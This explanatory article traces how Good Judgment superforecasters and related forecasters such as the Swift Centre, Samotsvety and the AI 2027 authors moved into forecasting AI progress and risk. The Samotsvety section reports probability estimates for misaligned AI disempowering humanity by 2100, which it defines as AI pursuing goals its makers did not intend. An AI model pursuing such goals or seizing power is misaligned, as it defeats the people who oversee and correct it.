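# Good Judgment forecasters who moved into AI forecasting

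## What did Good Judgment develop, and who counts as its alumni?

Good Judgment is the name of both a research project and the company that grew out of it. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, a university team that won a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community. Between 2011 and 2015, the project recruited thousands of volunteers to estimate the probabilities of world events. The company, Good Judgment Inc, sells forecasts and training and runs Good Judgment Open, a public website where anyone can make forecasts and receive a score. The forecasters with the best records are called "superforecasters", a word the company uses as a trademark. Some of Good Judgment's staff and forecasters later founded, joined or advised other groups, several of which now estimate the risks of artificial intelligence (AI).

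### The tournament

Tetlock had earlier spent years scoring the political predictions of 284 experts, who were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models. He had to promise them anonymity, and the study had no winners or losers. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that the study was not designed to show how good forecasts could get.

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded a contest that gave five university-based teams the same questions, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012, or whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Each team could recruit, train and combine its forecasters as it liked. Over four years, the Good Judgment Project studied more than a million forecasts on over 500 questions, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*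 (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019).

IARPA wanted teams to beat the simple average of a control group by 20% in the first year and by 50% in the fourth. The project beat it by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to figures from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* collected in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019). IARPA then stopped funding the other university teams, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, so for its last two years the project competed against control groups and benchmarks instead of its original rivals. The project later spun off Good Judgment Inc, and some of the superforecasters formed ties with the company.

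### The Brier score

IARPA ranked the teams by Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over days and questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

The tournament used an older, two-sided version, which adds the squared gap for the "no" side and so doubles both numbers, to 0.08 and 1.28. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on the one-sided version and 0.5 on the two-sided one. The two versions are easy to mix up. Mellers and colleagues set out the two-sided sum for a 60% forecast but give the results as 0.16 and 0.36 instead of the correct 0.32 and 0.72. When the project's researchers call one group 30% more accurate than another, they appear to mean that its Brier score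 was 30% lower.

The rule rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports t, the expected one-sided score is p(1 − p) + (t − p)², where lower is better, and it is smallest when t equals p.

A good score requires both calibration and resolution. A forecaster is calibrated if their probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given 80% happen about 80% of the time. Giving the long-run average for every question can achieve this, but such forecasts aren't useful. Resolution is the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. A forecaster who says 80% and is right 80% of the time averages 0.32 on the two-sided scale, roughly the middle of the tournament's field by Kokotajlo's estimate, while one who says 93% and is right 93% of the time averages 0.13, close to the best.

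### Selection, training and teams

The project ran experiments inside the contest, randomly assigning volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without training (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). The scores below are two-sided and come from the second year. The columns show how far into the period a question was open people made their forecasts.

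| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The bottom row shows the effect of selection. After the first year, the project took the top 2% by score, 60 people, and put them in five teams of twelve. Mellers and colleagues report in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) that the group's accuracy held up two years in a row, although some experts the researchers consulted had predicted that its luck would run out. Individuals moved in and out of the top group, with about 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from one year to the next.

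It is harder to say how much of this is talent, because the project had no comparison group of equally good forecasters in ordinary teams. The chosen 60 got a flattering title and able colleagues, and they worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question against 1.6 in regular teams. A Norwegian defence research institute later ran its own tournament with 1,375 participants and did not train its best forecasters or group them together. Paal reports in *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making* that their standardised scores nearly matched those of the first forecasts by Good Judgment's superforecasters. That is evidence for talent, though the Norwegian analysis was preliminary.

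Training took about 45 minutes. The more effective of two modules taught people to start from a reference class (how often similar events have happened before), average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence and other common biases. Training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% across the four years. Judging by the table, it helped people working alone most, and in the first week trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones. When forecasters tagged their explanations with the principles they had used, only the use of reference classes correlated with better accuracy. Kokotajlo suspects that questions with an obvious reference class may be easier.

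Team members used a website to post news, give reasons for their forecasts and criticise each other's reasoning. They did better than people who worked alone, although there had been a reasonable argument before the tournament that the independent errors of people working alone would cancel out in the average. The project also tested people who worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, and their results fell between the two. Tetlock and colleagues put the gain from teams or prediction markets at roughly 10%, about the same as from training.

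Teams could also be wrong together. For one question, forecasters estimated the chance that a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20% and lowered their estimates over the following weeks. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams ended with an average score of 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

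### Extremizing

The largest single gain came from the project's aggregation algorithm, which Tetlock and colleagues credit with a 35% improvement over a plain average. The algorithm gave more weight to people with good records and less to old forecasts, then "extremized" the group's answer by moving it further from 50%.

The reason for the last step is that averages are too timid. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, explain that people who know little about a question sensibly answer near 50%, and so dilute the answers of those who know more. Suppose half a group has good grounds for 90% and the other half has no idea and says 50%. The average is 70%. A common correction replaces the average p with

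pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is an exponent above 1. With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. An average of 50% stays put.

Random error has a similar effect, because someone whose best guess is 90% can err much further down than up. Jonathan Baron and colleagues describe both causes in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014).

The right exponent depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which cannot be determined from their forecasts alone. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015) illustrate this in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* with two coins, one fair and one with two heads. Somebody picks a coin at random and flips it, and it lands heads. The chance that it is the two-headed coin is now 2/3. If two people saw the same flip, their combined answer should stay at 2/3. If each saw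 a separate flip land heads, the answer should be 4/5, which is what an exponent of 2 gives. Ungar's team used exponents between 3 and 4 on the project's large and varied crowd. Superforecaster teams had already shared their information, so their forecasts often needed little or no extremizing.

Making the group's forecast more extreme is risky when the exponent is wrong. Moving from 70% to 84% improves the one-sided score from 0.09 to about 0.02 if the event happens and worsens it from 0.49 to 0.71 if it does not. The move improves the score on average only if events that the group puts at 70% happen more than about 77% of the time. One expert told Kokotajlo that later data made the algorithm's success in the tournament look like a fluke.

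### Superforecasters against intelligence analysts

The most famous claim about superforecasters is that they beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 30%. David Ignatius published the figure in the *Washington Post* in November 2013. Michael Story, a superforecaster who later founded the forecasting group Swift Centre, repeated it in Quillette's *Inside the Superforecasters* but warned that it rested on "unconfirmed leaks".

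Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the evidence in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). The study people cited was an unpublished one by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues. It used 139 questions to compare the project's best method with a prediction market open only to intelligence staff. The project scored 0.15 and the analysts' market 0.23, where lower is better, a gap of 34.7%.

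But the project's figure came from a pool of forecasts that its algorithm had weighted and extremized, while the analysts' figure was a market price. Goldstein's team found that the analysts' market and the project's own market did about equally well. A plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts, so the algorithm may account for much of the gap.

The winning pool also consisted mostly of ordinary volunteers, with only a few dozen superforecasters among them. Leech and Yagudin missed this at first and corrected their review after a reader objected and Good Judgment Inc confirmed the point. A 2017 article by Mellers and colleagues had contained the same error. Two of the company's staff, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, then wrote that it had no data directly comparing superforecasters with the analysts' market, and that its website had added to the confusion.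 They could offer only indirect evidence from the following year, when a superforecaster-only market did about as well as the algorithm that had beaten the analysts. They could not say where Ignatius got the 30%, since fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when the column appeared.

In a later article for the Institute for Progress, *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Leech and Yagudin estimated that the advantage on a fair comparison was 10%, which was not statistically significant. Even that figure is hard to interpret as a comparison of amateurs with experts. Christian Ruhl, commenting on the 2022 review, noted that analysts might have been forecasting outside their specialties, with a Horn of Africa specialist betting on the rouble, for example. But analysts chose whether to join the market, and David Mandel argued in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community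 prediction market* (2019) that this may have attracted the better forecasters among them.

The 30% claim should be dropped, but the project's forecasters and algorithm together did beat the analysts' market. Leech and Yagudin found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. They also thought, with 40% confidence, that expertise might help enough in a technical field such as machine learning to justify looking for forecasters among its practitioners. Neither is hostile to forecasting, and Yagudin co-leads Samotsvety, a forecasting group.

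### Who counts as alumni

"Alumni" suggests people who belonged to an institution and have left it. The word best fits former staff of Good Judgment Inc, who saw how the company chose questions and dealt with clients.

Superforecasters earn the title through their forecasting scores and need not have worked for Good Judgment. Story joined by answering an email that asked for volunteers, forecast on around 100 questions a year, and received $250 in Amazon vouchers. Superforecasters can answer questions for Good Judgment's clients while working for another forecasting group. Many who now work on AI have never formally left, so "superforecaster who also works at" another group is more accurate than "alumni", though clumsier.

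People who have only competed on Good Judgment Open, which anyone can join, have the weakest tie to the organisation. A high rank there is evidence of skill, and a strong record on the company's platforms can lead to the superforecaster title, but having an account does not make someone part of the organisation. The same person can move from the public site to the title to a staff job. Tetlock, who led the original research, fits none of these categories. He is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasts on high-stakes questions, including AI.

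The distinction between former employees and superforecasters affects how much a credential should count. A former employee knows the company's methods but may not have the outstanding score that a superforecaster has. Superforecasters earned their scores largely on geopolitical questions, which stayed open for an average of 102 days in the tournament's first two years. Most forecasts of AI risk have to cover a much longer period.

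## Why did Michael Story found the Swift Centre, and what has it done on AI?

Michael Story volunteered for the Good Judgment Project, became a superforecaster and then managing director of Good Judgment Inc, and in 2022 founded the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting in London. The centre is a non-profit with a panel of forecasters, some of them from the financial industry. It works for paying clients and publishes some of its forecasts.

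In January 2022 Story wrote on Twitter that, after years of forecasting and more than 1,000 questions, it was surprisingly hard to find a forecast that had changed what someone did and benefited them. He explained the remark in Telling the Future's *Michael Story on Making Useful Forecasts*, an interview with Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster who also works with the centre. Story said researchers had learned how to answer a given list of questions accurately, but decision makers usually have a vague worry about some country rather than a list. The most valuable forecast is often a warning about something they hadn't considered, which forecasters won't give if they wait for questions.

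### The case against tournaments and markets

Story argues in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* that tournaments are games and need players. Players want a fair contest, so organisers write narrow questions with indisputable answers, such as whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a given date. These questions overlap only a little with what a minister wants to know, which is how worried to be about North Korea and what to do about it.

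Tournaments are much better at measuring the people who take part. In Story's account, the Good Judgment Project was a study of people, and its main discovery was that consistently accurate forecasters exist. He has never heard anyone cite its forecasts except in anecdotes about the forecasters.

He estimates that running a tournament inside an organisation also costs at least six figures. Someone has to provide a platform and prizes, keep people interested, and spend many hours writing questions. Most employees don't enjoy forecasting. A firm with 100,000 staff can find the 100 or so enthusiasts it needs, but a small one will struggle.

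When organisations don't use forecasting, its advocates tend to blame bureaucratic politics or managers who dislike probabilities. Story agrees that these obstacles exist but finds the explanation self-serving. Some organisations were keen enough to set up a tournament or market and later dropped it, so they can hardly have been hostile to the idea.

Prediction markets, a seemingly cheap alternative where people bet on events and the price serves as the probability, attract traders only if they offer some reward, whether profit or fun. People who have run markets inside companies told Story that staff happily bet on entertaining questions and ignored the ones management cared about, such as whether a merger would go through. He doesn't think legal restrictions explain the lack of trading, because Britain allows prediction markets and the unusual ones on Betfair Exchange, a large British betting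 site, still attracted very little.

Samotsvety's *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021) also advised companies against internal markets, with exceptions such as questions about the wider economy. The group was much more confident that these markets fail to catch on than it was about why.

Story's remarks about weak demand now look dated. The betting platforms Kalshi and Polymarket each handle tens of billions of dollars a month, according to *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. But much of that money is bet on basketball players' statistics and five-minute moves in the price of bitcoin, which fits Story's point that traders don't come to answer a client's questions.

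Story would still use tournaments to find talent, and to get honest answers where people have strong reasons to lie. He recalls that during the pandemic, the superforecaster Jonny Kitson was telling people to plan for a vaccine while British politicians were briefing that the health minister was deluded to expect one soon. Superforecasters gave most of their useful advice on Twitter, in group chats and in private briefings, rather than on the official platforms. However, Story is recalling a friend's advice, and nobody counted the bad advice in the same chats.

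### Conditional forecasts

The centre instead gives its panel one broad topic and lets the forecasters work out the smaller questions and write down their reasoning. It emphasises conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. Clients need these when they have a choice to make. Suppose a government is equally likely to send troops abroad or keep them home, and forecasters put the chance of war at 20%. A client given only that figure couldn't tell whether the chance was 20% either way, or 5% if the troops go and 35% if they stay.

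The centre worked through an example in October 2022, after Vladimir Putin had discussed using nuclear weapons in the war in Ukraine (UnHerd, 2022). Its forecasters first put the chance of a hostile nuclear detonation in Europe within six months at 9.1%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 10/17/22* (2022). They then considered what would raise or lower the risk, and in their UnHerd article they associated a higher risk with major Russian losses of territory, such as Ukraine retaking cities in the Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions.

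They then estimated what would happen within 90 days if Russia used a nuclear weapon. The middle column below shows their estimates, from the Swift Centre's *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon*. The last column multiplies each estimate by 9.1% to give roughly the chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon and the outcome follows. This is only rough because the 9.1% covers a hostile detonation by any country, not just Russia.

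| Consequence | If Russia uses a nuclear weapon | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|
| A NATO country offensively enters Ukraine or its airspace | 58% | 5.3% |
| NATO countries sink more than 40% of Russia's Black Sea Fleet | 35% | 3.2% |
| The United States makes a nuclear strike on Russia | 11% | 1.0% |

The panel considered 11 other effects too, among them the impact on American and Russian GDP and on the likelihood of war over Taiwan.

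An investor or an aid agency could plan around these numbers. They would be less useful to a NATO government, because all three rows forecast what NATO countries themselves would do. To choose a response, the government would also need to know how likely Russia is to escalate if NATO sinks the fleet, and how likely if it doesn't. Even those forecasts would not show whether sinking the fleet changes the risk of escalation. Governments often send troops when a situation is already getting worse, so war can be more likely after a deployment even if the deployment didn't cause it.

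No nuclear weapon went off in Europe in those six months. The 9.1% forecast therefore has a very good one-sided Brier score of 0.008, but nobody can score the conditional forecasts, because their condition was never met. This is a recurring problem with the method, since many of the forecasts that matter most to a decision concern courses of action that nobody takes. Clients therefore have to judge the panel by its record on ordinary questions.

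### The 2025 score

That record is short. In 2025 the centre had an average Brier score of 0.115 on 13 public forecasts. If this is the one-sided version of the score, where always forecasting 50% earns 0.25, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave every event either a 13% or an 87% chance would expect to score about 0.11.

But a score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. If one of 13 events happened, someone who had given each a 10% chance would score (12 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 13, or about 0.07, without knowing anything about any particular event.

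Luck matters a great deal with so few questions. Suppose 10% is the right forecast for each of the 13 events, and the events are independent. There is a 25% chance that none happens (a score of 0.01), a 37% chance that one does (0.07) and a 24% chance that two do (0.13). So the same correct forecasts could score well below the centre's 0.115 or above it. A fair test would need other forecasters' answers to the same 13 questions, and preferably many more questions.

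The successes picked out by James Newport, the centre's executive director, have a similar weakness (Newport, 2026). He wrote that the centre had correctly forecast that India and Pakistan would not fight a significant war, that H5N1 bird flu would not cause a devastating pandemic, and that the oil market would withstand the conflict between Israel and Iran. Anyone who routinely bets against disaster would have got these right. He also wrote that the centre had identified the rising risk of US engagement in Venezuela weeks before the mainstream press did. That is closer to the kind of warning Story had in mind, but Newport did not give the probability or the date.

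### Work on AI

Little of the centre's AI work is public. Newport says it has worked with frontier AI companies to inform their decisions, and has led projects with the UK government and others on the security and capability risks of AI. His profile lists Google DeepMind as one of the organisations involved. In 2026 he said the centre was also advising a British minister's team on a central piece of policy, but he did not say whether it concerned AI. Story has spoken to a London audience about the centre's work on AI as it relates to finance, along with geopolitics and risks in the Pacific, according to EA UK's *AI, Geopolitics, and Finance*.

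Newport held several posts at the Treasury and was later head of policy at ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, where he co-wrote its plan *A Narrow Path*. His views on AI might affect the centre's work, but they seem more likely to influence which questions it takes up than the probabilities, which come from the panel.

The most detailed public example is a competition that the centre launched in February 2026. Its forecasters supplied five forecasts, with their reasons, covering:

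- how autonomously frontier AI systems can work
- jobs in British finance and IT
- a possible AI investment bubble
- weapons that operate without human control
- biological threats that language models help create

Entrants chose one and wrote a short brief for a named political leader, with options and a recommendation. The centre received 29 briefs, including one on India's exposure to a crash in the AI chip market and another on British doctrine for autonomous weapons.

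Newport explains the thinking in *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*. He argues that most work on AI safety policy identifies a problem or draws attention to it, then leaves officials to work out what to do. An official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation, so Newport would rather hand over finished advice or even draft legislation. He describes policy as predicting what is likely to happen and how an intervention would change that. In the competition, the panel forecast what was likely to happen, and entrants mostly had to work out the effects of interventions themselves. Those effects are harder to predict, and Story's conditional questions are meant to address them. Newport promised to help the best entrants reach decision makers. The forecasts looked 18 to 24 months ahead, so it is too early to score most of them.

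The centre's January 2026 list of technology questions to watch is harder still to score, because Newport gave no probability for any of them. He asked whether OpenAI or Anthropic would sell shares to the public that year, whether an AI system would exceed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a test built from unfamiliar visual puzzles, and whether a freely available Chinese model would beat closed Western ones at completing long tasks on its own. A six-person company had recently reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2 by adding a layer of software to existing models. Newport reported that some of the panel expected AI companies to build such techniques into their models and close the gap within the year, while others thought the remaining points would be much harder to gain.

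### Does forecasting deserve the money?

There are conflicting accounts of the centre's funding. *Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting* (2022), an EA Forum entry, records that by July 2022 the centre had received $2 million from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. Newport denies that the centre has received millions and says most of its earnings have come from client projects. Both accounts may be partly right. The Future Fund's money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022, so the centre may not have received or kept the whole grant. Newport does not mention the grant in the denial.

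He was replying to the 2026 EA Forum post. Its author had named the centre among the recipients of millions, and accepted the correction. The author had once been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, and wanted effective altruists to stop funding forecasting altogether. By the post's estimate, they had spent nearly $100 million on it. The author argued that they had little to show for it, because nobody could point to clearly better decisions the way charities could point to lives saved from malaria or hens freed from cages. The author suspected that forecasting had survived as part of the movement's culture because it is fun and feels productive. The author added that most of the money had gone to platforms and tools, whereas if forecasts were really valuable, funders would be paying teams to answer important questions.

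Newport agreed with much of this. He thought forecasting had probably received too much money, mostly misallocated to platforms and research, and he would spend only hundreds of thousands of dollars on keeping core public platforms going. But he argued that funders had never paid for the useful part, which is working directly with decision-makers. That is hard to reconcile with the $2 million grant, if the centre did receive it. He cited the centre's work for AI companies and the British government as evidence of value but could not give details. Even proof that a forecast changed a decision would not settle whether helping AI companies is good. One commenter worried that it might do harm by speeding up a dangerous technology, while another thought it very important that the companies know how dangerous their models are.

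Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), gave a longer defence. He said FRI had informed AI companies' policies on which safeguards their models need as they become more capable, and had advised senior US national security officials, but that he could share few details. The example that is easiest to check involved Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. Participants in an FRI tournament had predicted that AI systems would soon reach top scores on most existing tests. The results also suggested that progress on those tests did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's impact. Coefficient Giving later invited proposals for better tests and cited the tournament. Rosenberg says the funder told FRI that the forecasts had played a part.

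This is a modest example of a forecast affecting a decision, and the decision maker was a grant-giver already interested in forecasting. Rosenberg argued that think tanks and research groups such as Our World in Data are a fairer comparison than malaria charities, because their benefits are also spread thinly and hard to measure. He conceded that forecasting had fallen far short of his hopes.

One commenter replied that little of this defence would remain without AI, so funders should compare FRI with other work on AI safety, and that influencing a policy does not prove the policy improved. Rosenberg agreed with both points. He said FRI shows its confidential case studies to its funders and lets them judge, and that it hopes to publish more. The post's author warned that people employed in forecasting should expect to overrate its usefulness. That warning applies to Newport and Rosenberg,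 and also to Story, who admitted that his case for the Swift Centre was "talking my own book".

On the public evidence, the complaint that nobody has shown benefits to match $100 million is fair. Ending all funding is harder to justify, because much of the work is confidential and, if Newport's account is right, his kind of work has had little philanthropic support. Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform for predicting the results of social science studies, suggested pooling what people in the field know about unpublished projects to estimate their impact. She expected the vast majority of organisations interested in forecasts to do nothing substantive with them. She knew of no randomised trials that measure the effect, but was working on one.

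## How did Samotsvety and individual superforecasters move into AI work?

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety outside Good Judgment, while forecasting as a team on Foretell, a rival platform that later became INFER and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative. None of the three has the superforecaster title, though many people think of Samotsvety as a team of superforecasters. Its home page quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who once called it a team of "some of the best superforecasters in the world".

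Samotsvety's founders invited people with strong records and sensible comments, mainly from Good Judgment Open, plus a few from INFER and from Metaculus, another public forecasting site. In September 2022 Lifland wrote that a few members were also superforecasters, and others seem to have earned the title later. Eight of the 16 members with profiles in Samotsvety's *Team achievements* are superforecasters, including four of the 11 who made the group's 2022 AI forecasts. Two of the eight, Jared Leibowich and Tolga Bilge, also forecast for the Swift Centre.

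The founders' team easily won Foretell's first two seasons. Its relative score, which compares a team's Brier score with the crowd's (lower is better), was −0.912 in 2020, against −0.062 for the runner-up. In 2021 it was −3.259, against −0.889 for the runner-up and −0.267 for the platform's own "Pro Forecasters". A score of −3.259 must be a total over many questions, because even a two-sided Brier score cannot exceed 2. Teams that answer more questions can therefore build a bigger lead. The founders' scores on Good Judgment Open avoid this problem because they are averages, and they were 24 to 33% better than the median.

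### The 2022 AI forecasts

Over a few weekly meetings, Samotsvety members discussed a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Almost everyone gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, though Lifland had expected a lot of scepticism. A reader asked for the group's estimates, and the FTX Foundation, the FTX exchange's charity, sent three questions. Lifland surveyed ten colleagues and himself, and Samotsvety published the results in September 2022.

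| Event | All 11 forecasters | Range | The 5 not highly engaged in effective altruism before joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| "misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe" | 25% | 3–91.5% | 14% |
| "Transformative AI (TAI) by 2100, barring pre-TAI catastrophe" | 81% | 45–99.5% | 86% |
| "existential catastrophe from AI, conditional on AGI being developed by 2070" | 38% | 4–98% | 23% |
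| "AGI being developed in the next 20 years" | 32% | 10–70% | 26% |
| "AGI being developed by 2100" | 73% | 45–80% | 77% |

Misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. APS-AI is Carlsmith's term for AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their strategic position. Transformative AI would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the FTX Foundation defined roughly as AI that would transform the world as profoundly as cheap substitutes for all human labour would.

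The 25% is the chance of a takeover if no other catastrophe comes first, and a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. The 38% is higher partly because it is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070, and partly because it covers any existential catastrophe that AI causes, including one that results from human misuse.

Readers noticed that the 25% estimate was about ten times the 2–2.5% that Metaculus forecasters then gave for an AI catastrophe. The questions differed, since the Metaculus figure was for disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity, but that hardly explains a tenfold gap. Lifland put little weight on Metaculus because, he argued, its scoring encouraged shallow forecasts on many questions and anyone could join. He guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. He also ranked Samotsvety's numbers above those of superforecasters,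 but admitted that he was biased.

However, reading a long argument for AI risk does not necessarily make someone a better judge of it, and people who find the subject important are more likely to read the report and come to discuss it. Lifland also acknowledged that the group leaned towards effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, because some members had joined through social connections. He therefore reported the forecast of the five less involved members separately. Their 14% suggests that the lean explains part of the gap with Metaculus, though it was still about six times the Metaculus forecast. These five were hardly independent of the rest of the group, and several had become more involved in the movement since joining. If Lifland dropped their highest and lowest forecasts, as he did for the whole group, the 14% comes from three people.

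### How averaging changes the answer

The forecasts ranged from 3% to 91.5%, so the method of combining them makes a big difference. Samotsvety removed the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't).

Suppose one person gives a 1% chance of catastrophe and another gives 50%. The plain average is 25.5%. For the geometric mean, first convert both to odds:

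0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 0.0101 and 0.50 / 0.50 = 1

Multiply the two and take the square root, which gives about 0.1005. Then convert back to a probability:

0.1005 / (1 + 0.1005) ≈ 9%

If the first person changes 1% to 0.1%, the plain average barely moves, but the geometric mean falls to 3%. Anyone who gives a tiny number therefore has a lot of influence on the geometric mean, which is one reason to drop the extreme forecasts.

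The better method depends on why two people disagree. If both are making rough guesses from similar evidence, the geometric mean is a sensible compromise. But suppose only one of them understands the subject, and nobody can tell which. Then the right answer is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, and the plain average of 25.5% is correct. Disagreement about AI risk looks at least partly like this, because people start from very different views of how AI will develop.

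### Later forecasts

In January 2023, eight Samotsvety members made new forecasts for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They used a stricter definition of AGI: a system that can pass for human when skilled judges are trying to expose it, and when its human rivals are in the top 5% for general knowledge and can consult experts. On average, they gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2023). The year by which each member gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041.

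Four months earlier, the group had given only 32% by late 2042. Members said they had since thought more about how progress might go year by year, relied less on sceptical estimates from general historical patterns, and spent time using the latest systems. The change of definition makes it hard to tell how far their views had moved. The averaging method made almost no difference this time because everyone's forecast for 2030 lay between 20% and 40%. The geometric mean of odds was 30% instead of 31%.

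Epoch AI rated this forecast the best of the judgment-based forecasts in its review. The group was more cautious, noting that its record came mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that closed within 12 months.

In its most recent forecast, from October 2024, Samotsvety (2024) put the chance that AI directly causes more than a million deaths in a single year within the next decade at about 10%, compared with 23% for war and 22% for a natural pandemic. The group had earlier given 25% for a takeover by 2100, but that was a less concrete event over a longer period, so the lower figure doesn't mean the group had become less worried.

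Six members gave numbers for AI: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The geometric mean of the odds is 9.7%, while a plain average would have been 17.3%. One member gave a 40% chance of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within ten years. This member then put the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it arrives and 20% if it doesn't, counting wars fought with AI:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

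Someone who agreed with all of that except the inclusion of wars could reach a much lower figure. Another member said their estimate varied between 0.2% and 20%.

### Eli Lifland and *AI 2027*

Samotsvety published nothing more on its blog between October 2024 and May 2026, and by then its founders had other projects. Lifland is a research lead at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group funded mainly by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large donor. He also co-founded Sage, which builds the AI Village, a public experiment with AI agents. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls him "a superforecaster", but his credential is his rank on the RAND platform, where he was first when the post was published and is now second.

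The project's director is Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the 2019 review of Good Judgment's methods and later worked at OpenAI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes how a fictional company might automate its own AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues drew on trends, war games and expert comments, and wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next. They then discarded that draft and started again. They published two endings, one in which the race continues and a more hopeful one in which it slows.

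AI 2027 is a detailed story, which makes it very different from a Good Judgment question. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, but Lifland and his coauthors said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, and they included many numbers that people could check later. They also had to explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median was later because their probabilities had a long tail of later dates. Lifland's own median was 2031 at publication. By November 2025 it had moved to 2035, partly because the team had corrected its model.

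In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they revised this to about 75%. At 65%, the events they had set in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They could already have reported 75% in February by averaging over individual predictions instead of categories.

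The team now revises its forecast dates every few months. Its main milestone used to be the "Automated Coder", the point when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

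The first version of the model extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows what length would amount to an Automated Coder. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up engineers, subtract 1, and estimate how long the result takes to double. If AI makes an engineer 1.5 times as fast, the result is 0.5, and successive doublings would raise the engineer's speed to 2, 3 and then 5 times what it was without AI. They must still judge how large a speed-up would amount to an Automated Coder.

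In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues brought their forecast forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues used these figures to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect that AI will probably outdo a company's entire human research staff in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of that happening before 2029.

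That is a big change to make based on one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at 1.3 the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of only about 1.2 times. The authors published quickly because they thought the news was urgent, and said there might be errors, though probably none that would undermine the main conclusion.

The project has also moved from forecasting into advice. Its 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, recommends actions for American policymakers, whereas the authors had said that *AI 2027* was not a recommendation.

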